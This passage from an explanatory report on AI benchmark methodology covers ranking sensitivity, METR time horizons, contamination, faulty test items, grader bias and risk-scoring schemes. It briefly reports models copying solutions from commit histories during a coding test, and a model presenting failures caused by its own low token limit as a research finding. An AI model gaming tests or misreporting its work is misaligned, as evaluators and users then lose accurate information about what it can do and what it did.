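| Without T3 | 57.0 | 57.3 | C |
| Without T4 | 65.3 | 66.3 | C |
| T2 and T3 corrected for guessing (four options) | 47.3 | 46.3 | B |
| Min-max scaling, with A in the pool | 75 | 36 | B |
| z-scores, with A in the pool | 0.57 | −0.27 | B |
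| Geometric mean | 47.6 | 44.3 | B |
| Latent capability model, all slopes equal | 0.01 | 0 | B |

B leads in seven of the ten versions, but that share depends on which versions are in the list, so it isn't the probability that B is better. Adding two more ways of normalizing the scores could have made it nine of twelve. A more useful result is that B loses its lead if any one of the three tasks it wins is removed. With the geometric mean, however, B stays ahead when either T2 or T3 is removed, which we would miss by changing only one choice at a time.

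For random weights, this example has an exact answer. C leads on only one task, so its share of the draws is

9/(9+3) × 9/(9+3) × 9/(9+5) = 36%,

and B leads in the other 64%. Many of these draws are hard to defend, however, because in half of them a single task gets more than half the weight. If each weight instead starts between 0.5 and 1.5 times its equal share, before rescaling, B leads in 71% of draws. With the other three tasks weighted equally, B leads as long as T1 has less than 29% of the weight. A reader who knows what the score is for can judge that threshold more easily than either percentage.

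B's assumed score on T1 matters more than any of these choices. If B scored 74, it would tie with C under equal weights. If it scored 90, as the latent capability model predicted earlier, it would beat C on every task, and no set of weights could put C first. Running B on T1 would therefore do more to settle the ranking than further recalculation. The order would also be uncertain even if everyone agreed on the method, because B's half-point lead has a margin of error of about ±6 points, assuming independent errors.

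### METR's time horizon

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) is an unusually thorough sensitivity analysis of the time horizon, defined here as the task length, measured by how long humans take, at which a model succeeds half the time.

The test suite had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours. Each model typically attempted each task eight times. For every model, METR fits a horizon and a slope:

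chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (log horizon − log task length))).

The same curve gives the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which is the 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/slope). Claude Opus 4.6, the top model at the time, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a shallow slope of about 0.6.

Part of the shallowness came from a mistake in the fitting software, which penalized steep slopes (*regularization*) until March 3. This made every curve slightly too flat. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a flatter curve through those results reaches 50% at a longer task length. This makes a strong model's horizon too long, while a weak model's is too short. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Earlier models' 50% horizons changed less, though their 80% horizons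 changed more.

The logistic curve causes a similar problem. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. The fit penalizes a failure with a predicted probability of 0.1% three times as heavily as one with a predicted probability of 10%, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve. METR tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although this made its results strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

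METR then tried 11 other ways of fitting the data. Some gave all models the same slope, capped the chance of success at 99.5%, or used curves with thicker tails. Others assumed no particular shape for the curve. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. The estimates for most other models varied less.

| Change | Recent models' 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
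|---|---|---|
| Removing the penalty on steep slopes | Down by up to 20% | Generally up |
| Using another reasonable curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by as much as 100% |
| Using only private tasks | Usually within 5–10%, but down 40% for Opus 4.6 | Down for most recent models |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | Down 10–15% | Little change |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | Down perhaps 30% (0–60% is possible) | Up perhaps 20% (0–50% is possible) |
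| Dropping the family weights or the shortest tasks | Under 10% | Under 10% |

To see which version of the curve predicts best, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, refitted each model's curve and predicted the model's results on the missing family. The version with one slope for all models did best. It puts Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes, roughly 30% below the published figure. Several other versions, including the published one, predicted about equally well, so this test narrows the choice but doesn't settle it.

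A few tasks can change a model's score substantially. About 15% of METR's suite is public, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's time horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt at one of these tasks, which its predecessor had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at this kind of work.

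The errors in task lengths are large too. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. METR probably overestimated the lengths of the longest tasks in the suite, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. To gauge the effect, METR added extra noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. With this correction, four ways of fitting the curve gave fairly similar horizons for Opus 4.6, from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes. When METR also removed the public tasks, the range was 5 hours 9 minutes to 5 hours 36 minutes, less than half the published figure.

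METR concludes that other reasonable choices generally leave the estimates inside their confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. It also concludes that task selection is a bigger source of uncertainty. But most of these other choices lower the 50% horizon, so the published figures for the strongest models were probably too high, even if the intervals were wide enough to include better estimates.

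Such choices affect long-run trends less. Writing for METR, one of the measure's main authors gives a doubling time of six to seven months, so a 35% cut in a model's horizon moves it back by only about four months. But a choice that cuts one model's horizon by 40% and leaves its rivals' nearly unchanged can easily reverse the order near the top of the ranking. The same author sees little use in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

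METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 8, 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so the time horizon can't reliably rank two models that both measure above that. METR posted the warning on the day it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That was still the latest addition in August, when GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the models without an estimate.

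### Scores of 100% in the ECI

The ECI has a similar weakness at the top of the scale, in how it treats perfect scores. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the ECI switched to a Bayesian fit on November 4, 2026. Tim H pointed out the problem on November 17.

The logistic curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so no finite capability corresponds to a perfect expected score. With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, an expected score of 99% corresponds to a capability 22 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty, 99.9% to 33 points above, and 99.99% to 44. The beta distribution that describes the scatter can't produce exactly 0% or 100% either, so Epoch AI clips scores at 0.1% and 99.9%.

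Perfect scores occur on current benchmarks. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* lists a best score of 100% on the second version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists that version among the 59 benchmarks in the fit.

A model's other scores limit the effect. Suppose five benchmarks all have a slope of 0.21 and a noise level of 0.10. A model scores 50% on four of them. The fifth is easier, and the expected score at that capability is 90%, but the model scores 100%. If the difficulties, slopes and noise levels stay fixed, the model's best-fitting capability rises by an amount that depends on the clipping limit.

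| Perfect score recorded as | Rise in ECI |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.7 points |
| 99.9% | 1.4 points |
| 99.99% | 1.9 points |

Moving the limit one step either way changes the result by 0.5 to 0.7 points, even though the model's answers stay the same. This is small when models' scores range from 54 to 174, but Claude Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 Pro in the earlier table was only 0.8 points. In the full fit, a perfect score also affects the estimated slope and noise of its benchmark, which in turn affect other models' scores, so the real effect could be larger or smaller.

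None of the three limits is clearly right. A perfect score on 1,000 items is much stronger evidence of high accuracy than a perfect score on 20, but clipping turns both into 99.9%. A statistical model fitted to the number of correct answers would handle perfect scores without clipping and give the longer test more weight. But it would need item counts for every benchmark and some other way to account for AI models' specialties and differences in test settings. On December 1, Epoch AI's methodology still gave the same limits.

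### Why saturation makes these choices matter more

Near the top of a benchmark, a small change in score corresponds to a large change in capability. On a logistic curve,

error in capability ≈ error in score / (slope × p(1 − p)),

where p is the expected score. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the ECI. A score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 gives an estimate of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% gives 176 ± 4. The error is about 5.3 times as large because p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.0475.

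That calculation assumes scores are equally noisy across the scale. The ECI assumes the noise shrinks towards 0% and 100%, which makes the error grow more slowly.

| Expected score | Error in capability if noise is constant | Error in capability if noise shrinks as in the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 95% | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 25 | 5 |

The errors are multiples of the error at a score of 50%, where the two assumptions agree. At 99%, the errors they give differ by a factor of five. Such assumptions matter little for scores in the middle of the scale. Scores near the top are consistent with a wide range of capabilities, so the assumptions determine which of them looks most plausible. Opus 4.6's time horizon was sensitive to assumptions for the same reason, since the suite had few tasks long enough to show where its success rate fell to 50%.

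An evaluator can test how much a ranking depends on scores near 0% or 100% by removing all scores below 10% or above 90% and refitting. Every model in the ECI would still have at least four scores, because the entry rule already requires that many within the range. If two models then change places, their original order depended on scores that provide little evidence about which is more capable. Harder tasks would solve the problem for longer, but they are expensive to build, and for the longest ones METR often has only an estimate of how long a person would need to complete them.

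## Looking for errors that the interval leaves out

A sensitivity analysis usually starts from the same task scores in every version, so it can't show that those scores are wrong. A *systematic error*, or bias, pushes a score in one direction, and adding items narrows the interval without reducing the error.

Suppose A's true accuracy on items like those in T2 is 64%, but a sixth of the items were in its training data and it has memorized all of those answers. Its expected score is then 64 + 36/6 = 70%. With 100 items, the interval around a score of 70 runs from 61 to 79, which still includes 64. With 2,500 items and the same share leaked, the standard error falls to 0.9 points and the interval runs from 68 to 72. The 6-point bias is then more than six times the standard error, and almost no interval built this way would contain the true value. A bias of only one standard error cuts the coverage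 of a 95% interval to 83%, and a bias of two cuts it to 48%.

Averaging over tasks doesn't cancel biases that all point the same way. C's four-task average has a standard error of 2.1 points, but if each task score is 3 points too high, so is the average. But a bias that raises two models' scores equally cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. A ranking is therefore most at risk from errors that favor one model, which unequal test settings and unpublished scores can cause.

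Rerunning a test catches only some of these errors. Epoch AI compared developers' own scores on GPQA Diamond with its own results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the developer reported 86.4% and Epoch AI measured 84.8%, a gap of 0.6 standard errors. Epoch AI acknowledges that its standard errors wouldn't account for a systematic bias in its own method. Comparing the two scores also couldn't reveal leaked or faulty questions, because both come from the same test.

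### Items the model has seen before

*Contamination* means that test items, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. If a share c of the items leaked and the model has memorized them all, its score rises by c × (1 − p), where p is its true accuracy. Weaker models therefore gain more from the same leak. If a sixth of the items leaked, a model with a true accuracy of 90% gains 1.7 points, while A gains 6.

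OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave contamination as one of two reasons for abandoning the benchmark, which the company had introduced 18 months earlier. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) points out that developers already footnote the problem. Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 mention signs of memorization on a subset of problems in three versions of SWE-bench, and OpenAI's notes for GPT-5.5 carry a similar warning about SWE-Bench Pro, the intended successor to SWE-bench Verified.

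Ganhotra also cites a 2024 study of two older coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP. It found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most and least similar to their training data. Memorization may not explain the whole gap, since problems that are common online may also be easier.

A model can also find an answer during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. Reading logs of the model's actions would catch this copying, which screening the training data would miss.

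The best check for contamination is to write new items of the same kind and keep them private. Mercor, a company that sells data to AI developers, did this for GDPval, a test of professional work in 44 occupations.

| Model | Public items | Mercor's extended version | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
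| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable 5 is last on the public items and first on the new ones. The new items could be harder, so the drops alone don't prove contamination. The unequal drops are more suspicious. Grok 4.6 lost 10.9 points more than Fable 5, as we would expect if contamination had raised its public score more, though the new items might also suit Fable 5. Fable 5's 2.4-point lead over Opus 5 on the new items would be well within chance on a test of a few hundred items.

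An easier check uses dated test items. LiveCodeBench, for instance, records when each of its coding problems was published, so an evaluator can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training data ends. A sudden drop at that date suggests that the model memorized earlier problems, unless the problems also became harder around then.

### Faulty items and answer keys

Faulty items can make a score too low or too high. In coding tests, a common fault is a check that rejects working solutions for not meeting a requirement missing from the instructions, such as a specific name for a helper function. If a share f of the items reject every correct answer, no model can score above 1 − f without cheating, and the gap between any two models shrinks by a fraction f, provided each model solves the faulty items at the same rate as the rest.

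OpenAI's February audit of SWE-bench Verified covered the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected working solutions. The best models had solved 80.9% of the benchmark, leaving about 96 problems unsolved. Faulty tests could therefore explain most of the remaining failures, and a gain of a point or two at that level is weak evidence of greater skill.

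OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's problems are broken. Ganhotra reports that scores on the public part of the test climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But if 30% of the problems are broken, the sound ones account for at most 70 points, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those may have had overly lenient tests. On others, the model may have guessed the hidden requirement or memorized the original solution, including its function names. A broken problem can therefore reward contamination and penalize a model that works out its own solution.

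In October, *The Epoch Brief* announced Benchmark Reviews, an auditing initiative meant to be a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. It labels each benchmark it reviews as verified, flawed or lacking enough information to judge. Readers can't tell from the label "flawed" alone how much fixing the items would change the scores.

Stanford HAI warns that flawed test items can promote weak models and penalize better ones. An evaluator can look for these items in the item-level results, since an item that strong models fail and weak models pass often has a wrong answer key. People then have to read the flagged items, as five software engineers did for each suspect problem in SWE-Bench Pro.

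The choice of which items to review can itself create bias. If reviewers inspect only the leader's failures, their corrections can raise the leader's score but never lower it. OpenAI's review of commonly failed problems in SWE-bench Verified was well suited to finding tests that were too strict, but not tests that were too lenient. A safer audit adds a random sample of all the items and hides which models passed them. The evaluator can then rank the models again on the items that pass the audit. Outsiders can't do this for either SWE-bench audit because, as Ganhotra notes, OpenAI published its findings without the labels for individual problems.

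### Graders with preferences

Random grading mistakes tend to cancel over many answers, but a preference for one model's style doesn't. AI graders often prefer longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured this on a test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's. The same model won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be wordy. A statistical correction for length narrowed that range to 41.9% to 51.6%. However, the correction can also remove credit that a longer answer deserves for containing more of what the user needs.

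Some graders also favor their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models better at recognizing their own text also preferred it more strongly. When a leaderboard uses one developer's model as the grader, that developer's other models could also get inflated scores, especially if they write in a similar style.

One easy check is to score the same answers with a second grading model from another developer. If the two graders rank two models differently, the evaluator shouldn't report a winner. If they agree, both may still be biased toward long or confident answers.

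Human graders who don't know which model wrote an answer provide a stronger check, but they are expensive. If the difference between the human and AI grades has a variance of 0.1, about the same as in the earlier example of rechecking A's answers, the evaluator needs to recheck about 630 answers per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point bias toward one of two models. With 50 answers per model, the evaluator would catch only a very large bias.

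### The best of many variants

A developer may test ten versions of a model and publish the best score. If all ten are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be on average 3.1 points (1.54 standard errors) above the true value. The usual 95% interval around that score will contain the true value only 78% of the time. The bias comes entirely from selecting the highest score, since each version's score is unbiased on its own.

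The inflation is smaller when all the variants are tested on the same items, because an easy set raises every score without affecting which variant wins. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the inflation falls from 3.1 points to 1.4. It is also smaller when the variants' true scores differ. If those scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and the errors are independent again, the winner will typically score 4.4 points above the average variant, and half of that lead will be luck.

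*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some developers could test many private variants on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers from two anonymous models, and publish only the score they preferred. It also reported that Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. If those 27 had been equally good and their errors independent, the best score would have been about two standard errors too high on average.

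LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that testing before release was open to all developers and helped them find the version people liked best. It also objected to treating models as equally good when they differ, and argued that fresh votes soon remove the effect of selection. That last point is correct if the published score uses only votes cast after the developer has chosen a version. If a quarter of the votes come from the private test, about a quarter of the inflation remains. Fresh votes also can't remove voters' preference for a certain style, so a developer who picks the version with the most appealing style keeps that advantage.

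Evaluators can check whether the chosen variant's score is inflated by retesting it on new items and publishing the result. If a retest isn't possible, readers can still estimate how large the inflation could be from the number of variants tested.

### Whether the score measures what its name says

A score can be free of all these errors and still measure the wrong thing. *Validity* is how well a score supports the claim people make with it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of benchmark shortcomings and lists poor validity among the systemic flaws. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends defining the phenomenon first, then measuring it and nothing else. This is hard for a composite called an intelligence or capabilities index, because people disagree about what "intelligence" and "capabilities" include. It is easier to test a narrower claim,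 such as that models with higher scores do better on work outside the index.

The internal structure of the results may reveal some of these errors. Hardy and colleagues analyzed the answers of more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They compared six accounts of what produces the scores by testing how well each predicted answers left out of the fit. They scored each account by the chance that it gave a correct answer a higher predicted value than a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

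| What produces the scores | Accuracy on left-out answers |
|---|---|
| One general ability | 0.90 |
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.95 |
| Benchmark abilities that all depend on a general one | 0.94 |
| Related abilities, one for each benchmark | 0.73 |
| A general ability plus an unrelated extra one for each benchmark | 0.95 |
| The same, but with related extra abilities | 0.77 |

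A single general ability works fairly well, which supports using one number as a summary. Adding an extra ability for each benchmark works better. The most flexible account, in the last row, fits the overall pattern of the data slightly better than any other but predicts left-out answers much worse, which suggests that it partly fits noise.

None of the six accounted for all the correlations between items. Scores on some items rose and fell together for reasons unrelated to the abilities the benchmarks are supposed to measure. If the cause is an unintended skill, such as following an answer format, every item that needs the skill adds error in the same direction.

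Hardy and colleagues also found that who submitted a model accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, more than its architecture or the way its developers had adapted it after training. Submitters also differ in their training methods and documentation, so this figure doesn't mean that they inflated their scores. When estimated from raw scores, the gain from making a model larger had a reliability of only 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, because it varied so much between benchmarks and groups of models. Using the general ability instead of the raw score raised the reliability to 0.97.

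Many of the 4,000 models are modified copies of a few originals, so they provide less evidence than 4,000 independent models would. The leaderboard also covers openly available models on question-and-answer tests, and its structure may not hold for current models working with tools.

### Real work as an outside test

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models regular tasks from Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first in October, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. By the November round, their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led the ECI. Hong reported that no model met the employee standard in that round.

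A single error can make the rest of a model's work useless, however many other requirements it meets, so meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't mean that the model can do 65% of the job. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues say that a manager would have rejected or returned every October output if a person had submitted it.

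The test shows that a model can lead the ECI without being able to replace an employee. This doesn't contradict the index, which was built to compare models with one another and doesn't define a score that is good enough for a job.

The test does not show that the ECI ranks models wrongly either. The October leaders, Fable 5.1 and Astra, were also the top two on the ECI at the time. Six models are too few to conclude much more, because a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Even a strong result would apply only to the kinds of work that one research organization does.

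The choice of tasks also makes failure more likely. Epoch AI removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart in one try, and the staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI removes tasks once a model can do them, models will keep falling short on those that remain. Readers therefore can't use the result to estimate what share of Epoch AI's work a model could take over.

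The Remote Labor Index provides a second comparison. It tests models on freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the work. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports success rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also has the highest ECI of the three. GPT-5.5 scores a point higher than Opus 4.8 on the ECI but lower on the Remote Labor Index. However, the test has only 240 projects, so Opus 4.8 succeeded on about 20 and GPT-5.5 on about 15, a difference that could easily be chance.

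Even tests of paid work leave out part of a job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but the assignments are well defined and mostly self-contained. An employee often has to work out what the assignment should be, and a model could score well on these tests without being able to do that.

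## Combining likelihood and severity into a risk score

A more capable model may also be able to do more harm, and its average capability score is a poor measure of how much. An average also lets good results offset bad ones, but refusing to write insults doesn't make a model safer if it helps with a serious crime. On the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, where lower is safer, a model that scores 10 on all six tests gets the same index as one that scores 0 on five and 60 on the sixth.

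A risk score should instead reflect how likely each harm is and how large it would be.

### Adding, multiplying or taking the maximum

Suppose a company estimates each model's chance of causing each of three kinds of incident in a year of use, for models A and B, and expresses the severity of each kind in the same units.

| Incident | Harm | Chance with A | Chance with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 unit | 2% | 8% |
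| Serious | 100 units | 1% | 4% |
| Severe | 10,000 units | 0.4% | 0.1% |

*Expected harm* multiplies each chance by the size of the harm and adds the products:

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ.

For A, that is 0.02 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 + 0.004 × 10,000, or 41.0 units a year.

| Rule | A | B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the chances | 3.4% | 12.1% | A |
| Largest chance | 2% | 8% | A |
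| Largest product of chance and harm | 40 | 10 | B |
| Expected harm | 41.0 | 14.1 | B |

The first two rules ignore severity, so A's low rate of minor incidents hides its higher rate of severe ones. The last two rules agree here but can differ. For example, a model with five hazards that each contribute 10 units would have a lower maximum but a higher expected harm than A.

The maximum also depends on how the evaluator groups the hazards. If the company splits severe incidents into five equally likely kinds, A's largest product falls from 40 to 8, although A has not changed and its expected harm stays at 41.0. Maximums are therefore comparable between models only if the evaluator uses the same list of hazards for both.

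Calculating expected harm requires numbers that may be hard to defend, especially the amount of harm assigned to a severe incident. The company can check how much this matters by finding the value for a severe incident at which the models' ranking changes. B is safer as long as a severe incident counts for more than about 1,020 units, or roughly ten serious incidents. Most people could say whether they think a severe incident is worse than ten serious ones, even if they couldn't justify the figure of 10,000.

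A 0.1% chance of losing 10,000 units has the same expected harm as a certain loss of 10, but people may reasonably want extra protection against harm that can't be undone. One solution is to compare models by expected harm and set a separate limit on the chance of each severe harm.

### Why multiplying levels can reverse a ranking

Assessors often lack these numbers, so they rate likelihood and severity on scales such as 1 to 5 instead. These ratings are *ordinal*, meaning that they put levels in order without fixing the distances between them. Multiplying them can rank two hazards in the wrong order.

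| | Likelihood | Severity | Product of levels | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard X | Level 2 (1%) | Level 3 (10 units) | 6 | 0.1 |
| Hazard Y | Level 1 (0.1%) | Level 4 (1,000 units) | 4 | 1 |

Hazard X has the higher score but a tenth of the expected harm. Going from severity level 3 to level 4 multiplies the harm by 100 but the score by only 1.33.

Adding the levels gives a tie at 5, which is also wrong. Adding works only if every step on both scales multiplies the chance or the harm by the same factor. The levels are then logarithms with the same base, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the chance by the harm. Here one step multiplies likelihood by 10 but severity by 100.

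Many organizations put such ratings in a *risk matrix*, a grid of likelihood and severity levels in which each cell has a risk rating such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. If the more severe hazards are also rarer, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random.

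For example, suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, with anything above 0.5 counting as high, and every hazard's frequency is 0.75 minus its severity. The matrix rates a hazard medium if exactly one of the two is high, and low if neither is. A hazard with severity 0.1 and frequency 0.65 is medium, with a risk of 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065. A hazard with severity 0.3 and frequency 0.45 is low, with a risk of 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135. In this example, every medium hazard carries less risk than every low one.

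Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, point out that this pattern is common in practice because people work hardest to prevent the worst outcomes. They tested Cox's warning on 12 infection hazards from blood transfusions in Canada, where frequency and severity had a rank correlation of −0.81. The matrix correctly put the two largest risks in a higher category than the other ten, but its "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000.

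Vatanpour and colleagues found reversals only when they added four artificial hazards based on a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated medium despite posing less risk than a hazard rated low. They conclude that organizations should not abandon matrices entirely, but should use them to inform decisions rather than drive them. The evidence for this cautious defense is thin, since only two of the real hazards were outside the lowest category. Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner, defends matrices as a way to get timely results in a workshop and to display complex information. Neither defense supports using the ratings to rank two models with similar risks.

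*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomized experiments with 2,699 people in total. Readers understood a matrix better when its labels grew as the quantities did (1, 5, 25) than when they ran 1, 2, 3, though a matrix wasn't always better than plain text. Multiplying such labels also puts risks in the right order if the labels match the real ratios. With likelihoods of 1 and 10 and severities of 10 and 1,000, X scores 100 (10 × 10) and Y scores 1,000 (1 × 1,000). *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) goes further and argues for replacing levels with numerical ranges and probability distributions throughout.

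### NVIDIA's scale from 1 to 64

Companies do multiply levels when they assess AI. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe how the chipmaker NVIDIA scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability).

Frequency runs from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one. Each of the other four ratings is 0.5, 1 or 2, so each bracket lies between 1 and 4. A permanent, instantaneous hazard that is random and hidden and has a very low probability scores 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. A highly probable hazard with a 1 on the other four ratings also scores 4 × 2 × 2 = 16. Whether these two risks are equal depends on the probabilities that the four frequency levels represent, which the document doesn't give.

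The formula's biggest gap is in severity, which depends only on how long a harm lasts and how quickly it begins. Severity doesn't include how many people are hurt or how badly, so a sudden, permanent harm gets the same severity whether it affects one person or a million.

In the document's worked example, a model that could spread disinformation has an initial score of 49. No combination of the listed levels produces 49, so an assessor could not reproduce this score. The nearest possible scores are 48 and 64. The example is part of a template and may be only illustrative.

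Simkin and colleagues argue that the exact size of a risk provides little insight and that comparing risks across models and hazards is more useful. But products of ordinal ratings are least reliable for that comparison. The score is easier to defend as a record of what each safeguard is meant to change. In the same example, blocking toxic prompts lowers the likelihood, limiting request rates slows the onset, and a watermark makes the harm easier to detect.

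NVIDIA's preliminary assessment uses the maximum instead. It rates a product from 1 to 5 on intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest rating determines how much oversight the product needs. A shop's recommendation engine that acts without user approval would score 1 on intended use, 1 on capabilities and 5 on autonomy. With the average, 2.3, it would need little more than documentation by the engineers, but with the maximum it goes to an independent committee. Using the maximum is safer when one property is enough to make a product dangerous.

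### CORTEX and its simulated intervals

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, propose a score that comes with a simulated range. It starts with likelihood and impact, each rated up to 5, and converts their product:

U = 1 − e^(−3 × likelihood × impact / 25).

U then has a weight of 35% in an average with five *modifiers*. These are numbers between 0 and 1 for the sensitivity of the setting, the level of regulation, technical exposure, public access and the risk left after safeguards.

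The last step is an average, so a hazard with zero likelihood still gets a substantial score. For a general-purpose chatbot, the modifiers alone contribute 0.438, and a hazard with the highest possible likelihood and impact scores only 0.770. Risks are rated "critical" from 0.85 and "minimal" below 0.30, so no hazard of this chatbot can get either rating.

The curve also flattens at the top, although Muhammad and colleagues intend it to make the most serious combinations stand out. The final score rises by 0.158 when likelihood × impact increases from 0 to 5, but by only 0.014 when the product increases from 20 to 25.

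Likelihood comes from incident counts in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of over 1,200 reported events. These counts depend on how widely people use a system and on what the press notices, so they are not rates. Two of the 29 hazard groups received a likelihood of 0, although one had two recorded incidents and the other had three.

The framework shows uncertainty by drawing random values for all the inputs and recalculating the score. In the demonstration, likelihood and impact vary by up to 10% either way, and the modifiers follow bell curves with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.05. The top hazard, discriminatory outcomes, has a median score of 0.769 and a 90th percentile of 0.783.

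The paper describes these input ranges as expert-defined or context-sensitive and doesn't estimate them from repeated measurements. The intervals are narrow because the assumed ranges are narrow. The assumed spread in the modifiers alone gives the score a standard deviation of 0.010, and the published standard deviations are between 0.011 and 0.015. If the assessors had assumed twice the spread, the intervals would be about twice as wide. The intervals show how the score responds to small changes in its inputs, but they aren't confidence intervals for the risk. Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge underreporting in the incident data and say that the full calculation doesn't formally propagate the uncertainty in subjective modifier values.

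Within one system, the modifiers are the same for every hazard, so CORTEX ranks the 29 groups exactly as the product of the two ordinal ratings does.

### From failure rates to expected harm

Most safety benchmarks don't rate severity. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that 166, or 79%, rely mainly or entirely on the share of tests a model passes or fails. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. A failure rate may be adequate for a test of one narrow harm. When a benchmark covers different harms, however, the rate counts mild and severe failures equally, as does the sum of the chances for A and B.

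Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying each failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 15.2% of requests for sexual content, a rate about seven times as high. In a collection of real conversations, sexual content was about 120 times as common as self-harm. By the suggested formula, failures on sexual content would happen roughly 820 times as often in use as failures on self-harm. (The paper prints a smaller figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from the formula.) Each self-harm failure would have to do about 820 times as much damage for the two categories to contribute equally to expected harm. That is possible, so we can't tell from the frequencies alone which problem is worse.

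The review also works through a full estimate of expected harm in money, for copyright claims against a medium-sized service:

1. The model fails on 0.6% of the relevant adversarial requests.
2. About 1% of all requests are of that kind.
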